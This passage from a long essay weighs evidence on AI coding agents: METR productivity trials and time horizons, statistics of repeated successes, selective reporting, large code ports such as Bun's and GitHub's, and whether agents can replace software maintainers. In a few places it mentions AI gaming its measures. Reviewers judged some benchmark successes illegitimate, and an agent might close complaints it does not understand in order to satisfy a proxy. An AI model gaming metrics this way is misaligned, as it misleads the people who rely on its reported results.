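METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) published these results in February and warned that the estimates were unreliable and probably understated the time saved.

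The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to give up AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

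In a made-up example, a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 10% less with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them by hand, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

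Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, but then even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to take part. All of these designs get more expensive as agents improve, because somebody has to be paid to do the work the slow way, without AI.

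A small trial is still affordable for a migration of thousands of similar files. Before the agents started, Asana could have randomly chosen 20 files for engineers to migrate by hand and another 20 for the agents, and recorded everyone's hours, including review time. The 20 files done by hand would have cost about $2,600 at Airbnb's rate or $40,000 at Asana's, but the engineers would have known after three or four files which estimate was closer and could have stopped there.

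This wouldn't work as well for a port like Bun's. Engineers could translate 20 files by hand and record the time, but the files couldn't run until the rest of the program existed. The recorded time would therefore leave out fixing the compiler errors and failing tests, which took up most of Sumner's 11 days. Someone would still have to estimate how long that work would have taken a team without agents.

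## Estimating how far one success carries

The agents successfully ported the ferry company's program, for far less than it would have cost to do the job by hand. A second ferry line now wants to know whether agents could port its booking program too. The answer depends on how often the agents would succeed if they repeated the first job, and on how closely the second program resembles the first.

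### What a run of successes rules out

Suppose agents succeed at a certain kind of port with probability p. Then n independent attempts will all succeed with probability p^n. If ten ports out of ten have worked, the true rate is very unlikely to be 50%, because agents that succeed half the time would manage ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. At the lowest rate that remains, p^n = 0.05, so

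lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes, with no failures | Lowest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

One success rules out only success rates below 5%, and after ten successes in a row the agents may still fail a quarter of the time. A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. With nine successes in ten attempts, the lower bound on the success rate falls to 61%. Showing 95% reliability takes 59 attempts if all succeed and 93 if one fails. Bun's port used $165,000 in tokens at list price, so 59 such ports would cost almost $10 million, and few companies will ever measure the reliability of whole campaigns this way.

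The bound also covers only the kind of job that the attempts sampled. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of test tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and stressed the need to define the range of tasks. Repeated attempts at one port are a particularly poor sample. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten successful ports of the same payroll program could mean only that this program is easy for the agent to port.

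### Attempts that nobody announces

The formula needs a count of every attempt, but readers usually hear only about the ones that worked. Hong and colleagues accepted 5.4% of the migrations in their benchmark. At that rate, twenty independent attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.946^20). A company could make twenty attempts and publish a truthful account of the one that worked. A reader who thought it was the only attempt would calculate a lower bound of 5% on the success rate, but one success in twenty gives a lower bound of about 0.3%.

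This can happen without anyone hiding anything. If twenty companies each try one port and only the successful one writes about it, readers still see only the success.

In one month of 2026, individual developers at Anthropic migrated ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines each. If they had tried only those ten, and had picked them at random, the lower bound on the success rate would be 74%. If they had started thirty and dropped twenty, the success rate would be one in three. Developers also tend to pick packages that look suitable, so the ten are a poor guide to the packages they didn't pick.

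Selective reporting is a problem in AI research too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, report the acceptances and never disclose the rejections. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) openly presents the best result from several campaigns in which agents designed a search system for telecom fault reports. The different setups reached similar best scores, so this choice probably didn't exaggerate the agents' ability much. But one of the models, GPT-OSS 120B, started its helper agents only once in dozens of attempts, and a genuine video of that attempt alone would have been very misleading.

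It helps if a campaign is public before anyone knows how it will end, as Bun's port was.

### Once in ten tries, or ten times out of ten

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Benchmark reports sometimes label these pass@k and pass^k, which are easy to confuse.

| Success rate of one attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
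|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Over 99.99% | 11% |
| 95% | Over 99.99% | 60% |

An agent that succeeds half the time has a near-perfect score in the middle column and a score near zero in the right-hand one. The middle column is relevant to a company with one program to port, because it can run the agent ten times and keep the best result, provided it can recognise a good port. A company that sells ports to ten customers and gets one attempt at each needs the right-hand column.

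The table assumes the attempts are independent, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest they often aren't. Suppose agents always succeed on a third of programs, always fail on another third, and succeed half the time on the rest. Their average success rate is still 50%. But for a randomly chosen program, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 99.9% to about 67%, because more attempts don't help with a program the agents can't port. The chance of all ten attempts succeeding rises from 0.1% to about 33%. After several failures on one program, a company should change the harness, the instructions or the model before paying for another try.

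### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how reliability falls as tasks get harder. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the model would succeed half the time. An agent may finish these tasks much sooner, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work alone for 12 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

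chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × 0.25^(1/b). With invented values of 12 hours for h and 0.8 for b, the 80% horizon is just over two hours and the 99% horizon is about two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

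Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, and notes that METR's report on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol has no 80% figure. But METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, which suggests that the 80% horizon is growing about as fast from a lower starting point.

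METR updated its measurements again in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that take judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

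The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) found that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. According to Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

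The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, so a maintainer who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from other benchmark scores with figures on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from error in the estimates, since METR hadn't measured those models directly, but it's a good reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon applies to work inside a company.

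A model with a 12-hour horizon can take part in a port that would keep three engineers busy for a year, so a finished port doesn't show that the model's horizon is a year. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Asana's 3,000 test files were close to that. Bun was harder to divide because its files had to compile and run together, but much of the work was still short jobs, such as fixing one compiler error.

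### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real projects that freelancers had been paid to do, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent's score is the share of projects on which people judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

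A failure rate from 2025 is therefore nearly useless for judging current models. But Fable 5.2 would still do worse work than a professional on almost three out of five of these projects. The choice of model also matters, since the other two leading models succeeded about half as often.

The second ferry line can't use 41.3% as its own chance of success, because few of these projects resemble a port of a large program. But unlike the published ports, the index includes failures as well as successes.

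### What one case can support

Social scientists have long disagreed about what a single case can show. In his textbook *Case Study Research*, Robert Yin says that a case study, like an experiment, generalises to a theory and not to a population. Bun's port can therefore support a theory, such as that agents can port a large program if thorough tests keep revealing their mistakes, but it can't show what share of ports succeed. Researchers can then check the theory's predictions that agents should succeed at porting other large programs with thorough tests and do worse where the tests are thin.

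Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that a carefully chosen case can support a broader conclusion. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents were damaging workers' brains. It studied a workplace that followed every safety rule, because if the solvents did harm there, they would probably do harm in less careful workplaces too. Flyvbjerg calls a case like this a critical case.

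Agents that can rewrite half a million lines may still fail at an ordinary change to a booking form, because the jobs that are hard for people often aren't the ones that are hard for agents. People overlook this when they treat a huge port as a critical case, which they often do without saying so. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were about as long in maths as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

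Even within software, the tasks that take people longest are not always the hardest for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were little harder for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily, so going from 30 minutes to five hours was a much bigger step for a model than going from three minutes to 30.

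Agents can also do the difficult engineering in a project and fail at the rest. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, and a repeat of one question with another model and harness failed in much the same ways. These researchers knew that agents had written the papers, which could have biased them. Even so, the quality of these agents' code was poor evidence that their research was good.

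A port can serve as a critical case only if it is hard in a way that matters to agents. A missing oracle, for example, makes a port harder for agents because they rely heavily on feedback about their errors.

### A refactoring without an oracle

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, describes a project of that kind, a refactoring (a reorganisation of existing code) with one new feature. The program is an AI coding assistant that runs inside the editor VS Code and has 717,725 lines of TypeScript. Much of it relied on the panel for an AI request staying open until the request finished, and closing the panel killed the request. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel while the AI kept working, and reopen the panel later without losing or repeating any output.

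None of the existing tests covered this behaviour, and there was no older version to compare against. The old tests could only show whether the rest of the program still worked. Abenhaïm had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol create the missing standard of correctness:

1. The agent wrote a specification from a description in ordinary language.
2. In fourteen separate sessions, it compared the specification with the real code and corrected it. It made about 85 corrections, and the number of files it expected to change grew from 110 to 160.
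3. Abenhaïm froze the specification and asked the agent to carry it out. The agent refused to make only part of the change, because that would have left the program broken. It proposed ten steps, and Abenhaïm had it work in three.
4. After fixing the compiler errors and failing tests, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification in seventeen more sessions, and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two sessions in a row had found nothing.

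Nobody ran the program until the end, and nobody reviewed the code. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. Abenhaïm saw no bugs on the first run or in roughly thirty later sessions, and the old tests showed no regressions.

The case supports the theory that an agent can make up for a missing oracle by writing a specification and repeatedly checking against it. But the number of corrections didn't fall steadily. There were two in the fifth session, seven in the sixth, and ten in the fifteenth, just before the final two sessions, which had none. Stopping after two sessions without corrections is therefore reasonable, but they aren't strong evidence that the code matched the specification. If the specification was wrong, none of the seventeen sessions would have revealed it.

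The formula for a run of successes also applies when no bug has been observed. If thirty bug-free sessions are a fair sample of future use, a bug could still appear in up to about 9.5% of sessions, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/30)).

Abenhaïm acknowledges most of the limits. He says the project is a single case that establishes no success rate and that it includes no comparison with another agent. His company distributes the agent, and he designed it, ran the project and wrote the report himself. He has published the specification and more than 1,500 pages of logs, but the program's code is private, so others can't repeat the work on the same material. The result may also depend on the model. He suggests that an independent operator try the method on a public codebase.

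Some conditions also favoured the agent. Abenhaïm had developed the whole program himself by the same method, over about 4,000 commits. The agent worked under instructions of about 250,000 characters, including hundreds of rules that came from its earlier failures. His request warned it about lost data and events happening in the wrong order. The project is strong evidence that agents can sometimes work without an oracle, but much weaker evidence about whether they could do so for a newcomer.

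### Features to match

To use these cases, the second ferry line needs to compare its project with them on the features that affect how agents work. Suppose the line has 300 tests, no written specification, and a booking program that is still running.

| Feature | Carlini's compiler | Bun's port | Abenhaïm's refactoring | Second ferry line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle: can anything check answers automatically? | GCC and several test suites | 60,624 tests | Old tests only; nothing for the new feature | 300 tests, plus the old program |
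| Existing behaviour to copy | GCC's | The Zig version's | None for the new feature | The old program's, quirks included |
| Written specification | The C standard | A guide to translating the code, not to what Bun should do | 55 pages, written by the agent | None |
| Public code that a model may have learned from | Several compilers | Bun itself | Not this program | None |
| Tolerance for error | High; nobody depended on it | Higher in the preview than in the full release | Fairly high; a mistake might lose an AI session | Low; customers pay wrong fares |

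A single mismatch can matter more than all the matches combined, so counting the matches would be a mistake. The ferry line has far fewer tests than Bun, but it can record the old program's answers to real bookings and check the new program against them. That would make Bun's port much better evidence for this job, and it would cost little compared with a failed campaign. The private code is less worrying, since Abenhaïm's agent coped with an unpublished program.

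The low tolerance for error is the hardest mismatch to remove. None of these cases shows that agents can port a program so that the new version charges customers correctly from the first day. The ferry line could run both programs side by side for a season and keep charging the old program's fares until the differences stop. It could also have agents port ten randomly chosen parts first. If all ten pass, the lower bound on the success rate for similar parts is 74%, based on the company's own code. That estimate would still leave out problems that appear only when all the parts run together.

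### What GitHub's port adds to Bun's

Bun's port is no longer the only one of its size. Toub led the port of GitHub's Copilot runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, which took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens. The 800,000 figure is the size of the Rust version, although InfoQ reports it as the number of lines migrated, so it can't be compared with the size of Bun's original Zig code.

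Sumner ported everything at once, whereas GitHub replaced its runtime piece by piece through 128 pull requests. GitHub ran its existing end-to-end tests against the new code throughout (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). The rest of GitHub's team kept adding features, so the agents were copying a changing program. Toub had 15 agent sessions work on separate branches for the part of the runtime that coordinates sessions.

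GitHub promoted the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to GitHub's software development kit. However, no one read all 800,000 lines.

A second success is most informative where it differs from the first. GitHub's port makes it less likely that Bun's success depended on Sumner himself, on Zig being fairly close to Rust, or on porting everything at once. The two ports also give a rough estimate of cost, at about 16 cents in tokens per line of new code for Bun's and about 15 cents for GitHub's. Those figures come from only two ports, both successful, and exclude staff time. If half of such ports failed after spending the same amount, each success would cost an average of about 30 cents a line in tokens.

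But the two ports also have a lot in common. Both teams had existing tests and a working original, and both had expert operators with colleagues nearby who knew the software. Both employers sell coding agents. Since none of this varied, the two ports can't show whether an ordinary company with poor tests would succeed.

Other cases have the same gap. Willison quotes Kling's account of the smaller port at Ladybird, for which Kling chose fairly self-contained, extensively tested parts of the JavaScript engine. *Grit* describes how Chacon used agents to rewrite Git, the program most developers use to track changes, as a Rust library that passes Git's entire test suite. Jaloza describes Microsoft's move from Python to Rust. People chose to try these ports and then chose to write about them, so they aren't a random sample of ports to Rust. If they were, five successes in a row would give a lower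 bound of 55% on the success rate. The cases also aren't independent, since Chacon got the idea for Grit from Carlini's compiler. As successes inspire similar projects, published cases will cluster around jobs that already looked promising.

Yin recommends choosing some cases because a theory predicts a different result. If good tests explain these successes, agents should struggle with a similar program that has few tests. A careful account of one such attempt, even if it failed, would be more informative than a sixth successful port.

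### Why large ports succeed while benchmark scores stay low

Four differences in conditions could largely explain why agents can port Bun and the Copilot runtime, yet so few migrations in Hong and colleagues' benchmark were acceptable.

**Visible tests.** The agents on both large ports could run the tests and try again, unlike the benchmark's agents. Suppose agents translate each of Bun's 1,448 files correctly 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. With one attempt at each file, the chance that every file is right is about one in two million. If the tests expose every mistake and the agents get up to three attempts at each file, that chance rises to 99.9%. Any mistakes the tests miss stay in the program.

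**Human steering.** The benchmark's agents worked alone, but people steered the agents in both large ports. People can rescue a campaign that would otherwise fail, so the success rate of steered campaigns reflects the people's work as well as the agents'.

Running Claude Opus 5 on each benchmark project cost about $75, while the two large ports each used more than $100,000 worth of tokens. The ports were also larger than any of the benchmark's projects, so the gap in spending per line is smaller than the gap in total spending. But the ports' operators could keep going when the work took longer than expected.

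Bun's port was held to a looser standard than the benchmark's runs. It would almost certainly have failed the benchmark's search for differences, but its team could fix regressions as people found them. On the benchmark, 17% of runs would have succeeded if they only had to pass the audit and every fixed check, and about 38% if they only had to pass the audit and 99% of those checks.

Choosing which ports to publish would widen the gap further, even if all four conditions were the same.

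An evaluator could measure these effects by rerunning some of the benchmark's projects and changing one condition at a time. One group of agents would see half of the tests, another would get an experienced operator for ten hours, and a third would get ten times the budget. The evaluator should grade every group with the same hidden checks, under both the strict standard and a looser one. If visible tests accounted for most of the improvement, the second ferry line should spend its money on recording old bookings before it starts. If the operator did, the ferry line should first find someone who can steer the agents.

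## Judging claims that AI can replace maintainers

Porting the ferry company's program was unlike most of what its two maintainers, Ines and Paul, do in an ordinary year. Six months after the port, the finance director overlooks this difference and asks why the company still pays them. The director assumes that agents can look after the new program because agents wrote it.

### The parts of the job

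| Part of the job | An example at the ferry company | What a finished port shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | Forty complaints arrive after a holiday weekend. Six describe the same fault, and one customer simply chose the wrong date | Very little, because failed tests are already specific and repeatable |
| Fixing faults | Return fares are a cent too high | A good deal, for faults that a test can detect |
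| Security response | A stranger privately reports a way to read other people's bookings | Some ability to write the fix, but not to judge the report or decide whom to warn |
| Compatibility promises | A harbour's scanners need the old barcode | That agents can preserve behaviour, but not that they know when to change it |
| Releases | A new version is ready on the Friday before the summer holidays | That agents can build the program, but not that they know when to publish it |
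| Refusing changes | The marketing department wants seat selection on ships without numbered seats | Nothing, because the agents' instructions were to finish the job |
| Answering for failures | The program sells the same car space twice | Nothing |

A port tests fixing faults better than it tests the rest of a maintainer's work. Sumner's agents fixed thousands of compiler errors and hundreds of failing test files, but each error or failure came with an exact description of what was wrong and a quick way to check the repair. A customer who writes that "the price was wrong" may not mention the ship, the date or the price she expected, and someone has to find out those details before the fault can be fixed.

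The last part, answering for failures, is different because no agent can pay compensation or lose its job. A person or company has to do it, whoever wrote the code, but it doesn't have to be a maintainer. The ferry company could buy insurance or sign a contract that makes a supplier pay for mistakes.

A maintainer can also lose their job to agents that can't do all of the work. Suppose Ines and Paul together work 70 hours a week, 45 of them on fixing faults. If agents take over those 45 hours, one person can do the other 25. The company has replaced one of its two maintainers, but it still needs a maintainer for almost everything in the table, and it has nobody to call when that person is ill. Anyone who claims that agents can replace maintainers should say whether they mean that a company would need fewer maintainers or none at all.

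### Waiting for the next change

Some faults have no effect until somebody changes the code. Suppose the agents wrote code that calculates the group discount separately in 14 places. The port passes every test because all 14 calculations are right, and no test of its output could distinguish it from a port with a single calculation. Later the company changes the discount, an agent updates only 13 of the calculations, and groups that book by telephone pay the old price. If the calculation had been in one place, the change would have taken a few minutes.

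Carlini's agents ran into this problem within two weeks, when new features kept breaking old ones. A close translation like Bun's delays the problem, because the new program inherits a design that people made and had worked with for years. Bun's port is therefore weaker evidence about agents' own designs than its size suggests.

A few months without problems don't prove that AI can replace maintainers either. If a randomly chosen 5% of the program's modules need a change each month, only about 14% will have needed one after three months, and 46% after a year. Any design faults in the rest will probably not have shown up yet. In practice the same modules tend to change repeatedly, so the true percentages are probably lower.

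Most benchmarks test one change at a time. SWE-EVO, from December 2025, instead tests whether agents can use release notes to turn one version of an established Python project into the next. A typical task touches about 21 files. GPT-5 completed 21% of the tasks, compared with 65% of the single problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the gap between the two scores is more useful than either score. But each task still starts from code that people wrote. To find out whether agents can maintain a program, a benchmark has to make them build on their own earlier work for long enough that bad decisions start to cause problems.

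### Bun after the merge

People have used Bun in practice for longer than any test could run. Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code in June 2026, the month after the merge, so many people were soon running it without choosing to.

The most useful outside report comes from Prisma, a company whose Compute service runs customers' programs on Bun. The service pauses programs when nobody is using them and wakes them when traffic returns. On the older Bun, two things went wrong:

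- Memory leaked. In one repeatable test, a program read the same stored file over and over and discarded it each time. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 readings. On the Rust preview, it stayed below about 118 MiB through 4,096 readings.
- After a pause, Bun treated dead database connections as live. New requests waited forever, with no error message. On the Rust preview, the connections recovered.

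Prisma had been repairing some of the leaks itself and didn't want to maintain a private version of Bun, so it launched its public beta on the preview. This is good evidence, because Prisma risked losing its own customers and had found both faults before the port existed. But it comes from comparing two builds, so it can't separate the effect of Rust from other changes made between them. Prisma limits its conclusion to the conditions its service depends on. It also thinks the translated code needs review, and its least Rust-like parts need rewriting in pieces small enough for a person to follow.

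The maintainers of yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, made the opposite decision. In *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026), which was circulating nine days after the merge, they announced that they would support no version of Bun later than 1.3.14, the last one built from the Zig code. They also raised the minimum supported version, for an unrelated security reason. They objected to the newer versions because Claude had done the rewrite and Bun's development seemed to be turning into vibe coding, in which people accept AI's code without reading it closely. They expected problems later and wanted to avoid them.

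The announcement doesn't mention any fault in the Rust version, so it isn't evidence that the port was bad. It does show that a project can lose other maintainers' trust even when every test passes. It is also an example of maintainers refusing a change, which was reasonable for volunteers who would have to deal with any resulting bug reports. yt-dlp still listed 1.3.14 as the upper limit after Bun's stable release.

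That release, version 1.4, came out on 20 August. Willison (2026) noticed that its announcement played down the rewrite in favour of new features. Bun reports that Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but attributes this to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules its clean-up, not to Rust. The announcement lists five authors. Bun still had a team, so its progress shows only what maintainers can do with agents.

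### What 202 fixes can mean

Version 1.4 fixed more than 2,900 issues. Fifteen days later, Bun (2026) announced version 1.4.1, which fixed 202 more. These counts don't prove that the port was full of faults, as a critic might argue, or that Bun was now easy to repair, as a supporter might.

The announcement of 1.4 covers everything since version 1.3.0, which was written in Zig, so it includes work from before the port. The list for 1.4.1 also mixes changes with different origins. One fix was to `fetch()`, which programs use to request data over the internet. The function could check a website's security certificate against a name supplied by the program's user instead of the name in the web address. Bun calls this an insecure default but doesn't say when it began. Another fix was to two password-hashing functions that had not been implemented and always returned an error. The release also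 brought in about 400 changes to the JavaScript engine that Bun takes from Apple's browser, some of which fixed faults that neither the agents nor Bun's team had introduced.

Finding out where a fault came from means running the same failing example on several versions:

| Last Zig version | Rust version as merged | Version 1.4.0 | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | An old fault that the port copied |
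| Works | Fails | Fails | The port |
| Works | Works | Fails | Work done after the port |
| Feature missing | Feature missing | Fails | A new feature |

Agents could do most of this, since a good bug report includes a short program that triggers the fault. A few cases would still need a person's judgement. For example, the miscount in Bun's table of filenames was an old fault, but the port made the table small enough for people to run into it.

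Even a sorted list would need a baseline, because a popular program gets more bug reports than an obscure one, and a team with agents may clear a backlog it would once have left for years. A fairer measure would be the number of serious faults per thousand users, counted over the same number of weeks after each release. It would also help to know how many of the 202 fixes later had to be corrected, which is closer to what a maintainer's employer cares about.

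### Whether anyone still understands the code

If an agent fails at a task, someone has to take over. *(Im)Paired Programming* tested how well people understand code after an agent has written it. Its 54 participants, all computer science students, built a small web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

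The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only short extracts of it. They had to recognise parts of the code, explain what an extract was for, and predict what would happen if it changed. Afterwards they had 20 minutes to add a way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time with only the chatbot.

As mentioned earlier, the agent's users understood their code much less. The results for beginners matter more for maintenance. Beginners who used the agent produced games as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood their games less well. An employer who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told which students would be able to fix one that broke.

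Reading the agent's changes more carefully may help. Students who approved each file got about 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by moving on to the next request. But these groups had only seven and six students, and the careful readers knew more to begin with. They still scored below the average of the students who had written the code themselves.

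The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and the game was tiny, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a professional using a current agent on half a million lines of code. An agent can also answer most of a maintainer's questions about the code, so a supporter of replacement could object that the test is irrelevant. But asking the agent works badly when it has misunderstood the code too, which is when a company most needs a person who understands it.

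### Upkeep at Spotify and Google

Agents come closest to continuous maintenance at companies with a lot of similar code. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes Honk, a background agent that carries out migrations across thousands of Spotify's repositories. Much of maintenance is work of this kind, because when a library changes, every program that uses it has to change too. Unlike a port, which happens once, these migrations keep coming, so Honk has to work repeatedly on code that people are still using.

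Two of the talk's themes give less support to the claim that AI can replace maintainers. An agent can open so many pull requests that they create a bottleneck, and the work of making repositories more alike suggests that some of Honk's success depends on people preparing the code for it. Someone also has to decide that a migration across thousands of repositories is worth doing. Such a migration covers one part of a maintainer's job thoroughly but very little of most other parts.

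Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes the same bottleneck on her team. Once agents were doing much of the coding, reviewing the changes and fitting them together became the slow part of the work.

Google DeepMind has published the most direct figures on how much of the work people still do. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language article on self-improving AI, AI was making 91.3% of the lab's code changes by September 2026, but only 11.9% of its merge requests (pull requests) were fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agents or rewrote important parts.

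Both sides can misuse the 88.1%. A merge request counted as fully autonomous if it involved fewer than three exchanges with a person, so even the 11.9% may have had some help. A request would fall into the 88.1% whether an engineer typed "yes", "carry on" and "use the newer logging library" or spent two days rewriting the agent's design. The figure counts requests rather than hours, and it can't show whether the agents would have managed without the help. Restarting a sample of the work without it, as with Ines's interventions, would test that.

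The figure also describes researchers and engineers building new AI systems. Routine repairs to a stable program might need less steering than that work, and deciding what to do about a harbour's old scanners might need more.

### How near is replacement?

The best argument that AI will soon replace maintainers starts with the speed of change. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by 2026. Agents and developers also completed one complex migration six times as fast as would have been possible a year earlier. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, describes AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If agents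 can help with that work, they should soon be able to handle a booking program.

Besides writing code, agents now review changes, search for security holes and carry out migrations. The healthcare platform studied by Ferris and Bonilla is a good example because its operator couldn't have maintained the code herself. An agent began each session by reading the project's rules and unfinished tasks, so lessons carried over. When the operator confirmed a fault, agents fixed it and searched for similar ones. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing them each other's answers.

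Agents can help without matching an ideal maintainer. Many programs have one tired volunteer, or nobody, like the RNA program STAR before its rewrite. Agents that handle complaints adequately would be an improvement for those programs, even if they would be a poor replacement for Ines.

The best counterargument is that all these figures describe the part of the job that was easiest to hand over. Developers at Google review the 75%. Ferris and Bonilla's operator still made the release decisions herself. When her automatic checks proved unreliable, adding another agent to check them gave her another result to judge.

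Maintenance also lacks the clear feedback that made ports suitable for agents. Huxiu makes a similar point about AI research, where a system with no direct test of success may learn to satisfy a substitute. An agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly could close ones it doesn't understand, and nobody would notice until customers complained again or stopped booking.

Rare incidents make an agent's maintenance record harder to judge. If a program has a serious incident once every two years on average, six months of maintenance has only about a 22% chance of including one. An agent could have an excellent record simply because nothing difficult happened. Meanwhile, the former maintainers forget the code or take other jobs, so if replacing them was a mistake, the company may not find out until it can no longer reverse the decision.

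On present evidence, agents can do much of the work maintainers do to fix reproducible bugs in well-tested programs, and some teams will need fewer people as a result. The evidence doesn't support leaving a program that people depend on without anyone who knows it. That would change if records of agents maintaining such a program showed that people had to do little, and that someone new to the program could have done that work.

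### A trial of replacement

A useful trial would give agents all the maintenance work for a year on programs that already have maintainers. Suppose an evaluator recruits twelve companies with similar booking programs and pairs the programs by size, number of users and quality of tests. A coin flip decides which program in each pair goes to the agents. The other program's maintainers keep working as usual, with whatever AI tools they already use. Banning those tools would make the agents look better than they are, because companies are choosing between agents and maintainers who can use AI tools.

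Before the coin flip, every maintainer gets a month to write down what a successor should know. The agents then receive all incoming work directly and unedited, including vague complaints, security reports, feature requests and notices from suppliers. If Ines first turned an angry email into a clear description of a fault, she would be sorting the report for the agents.

A year may not include enough difficult events, so outsiders should prepare some and introduce them to both programs in a pair on the same randomly chosen dates. They might send a private report of a real security hole, withdraw a library that the program uses, or ask for a feature that would break a promise to another customer. The agents' operators and the maintainers should know that such events will happen, but not what they will be.

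The maintainers of the agents' programs stay on call, and may step in only when:

- an agent asks them a question, in which case they answer that question and no others
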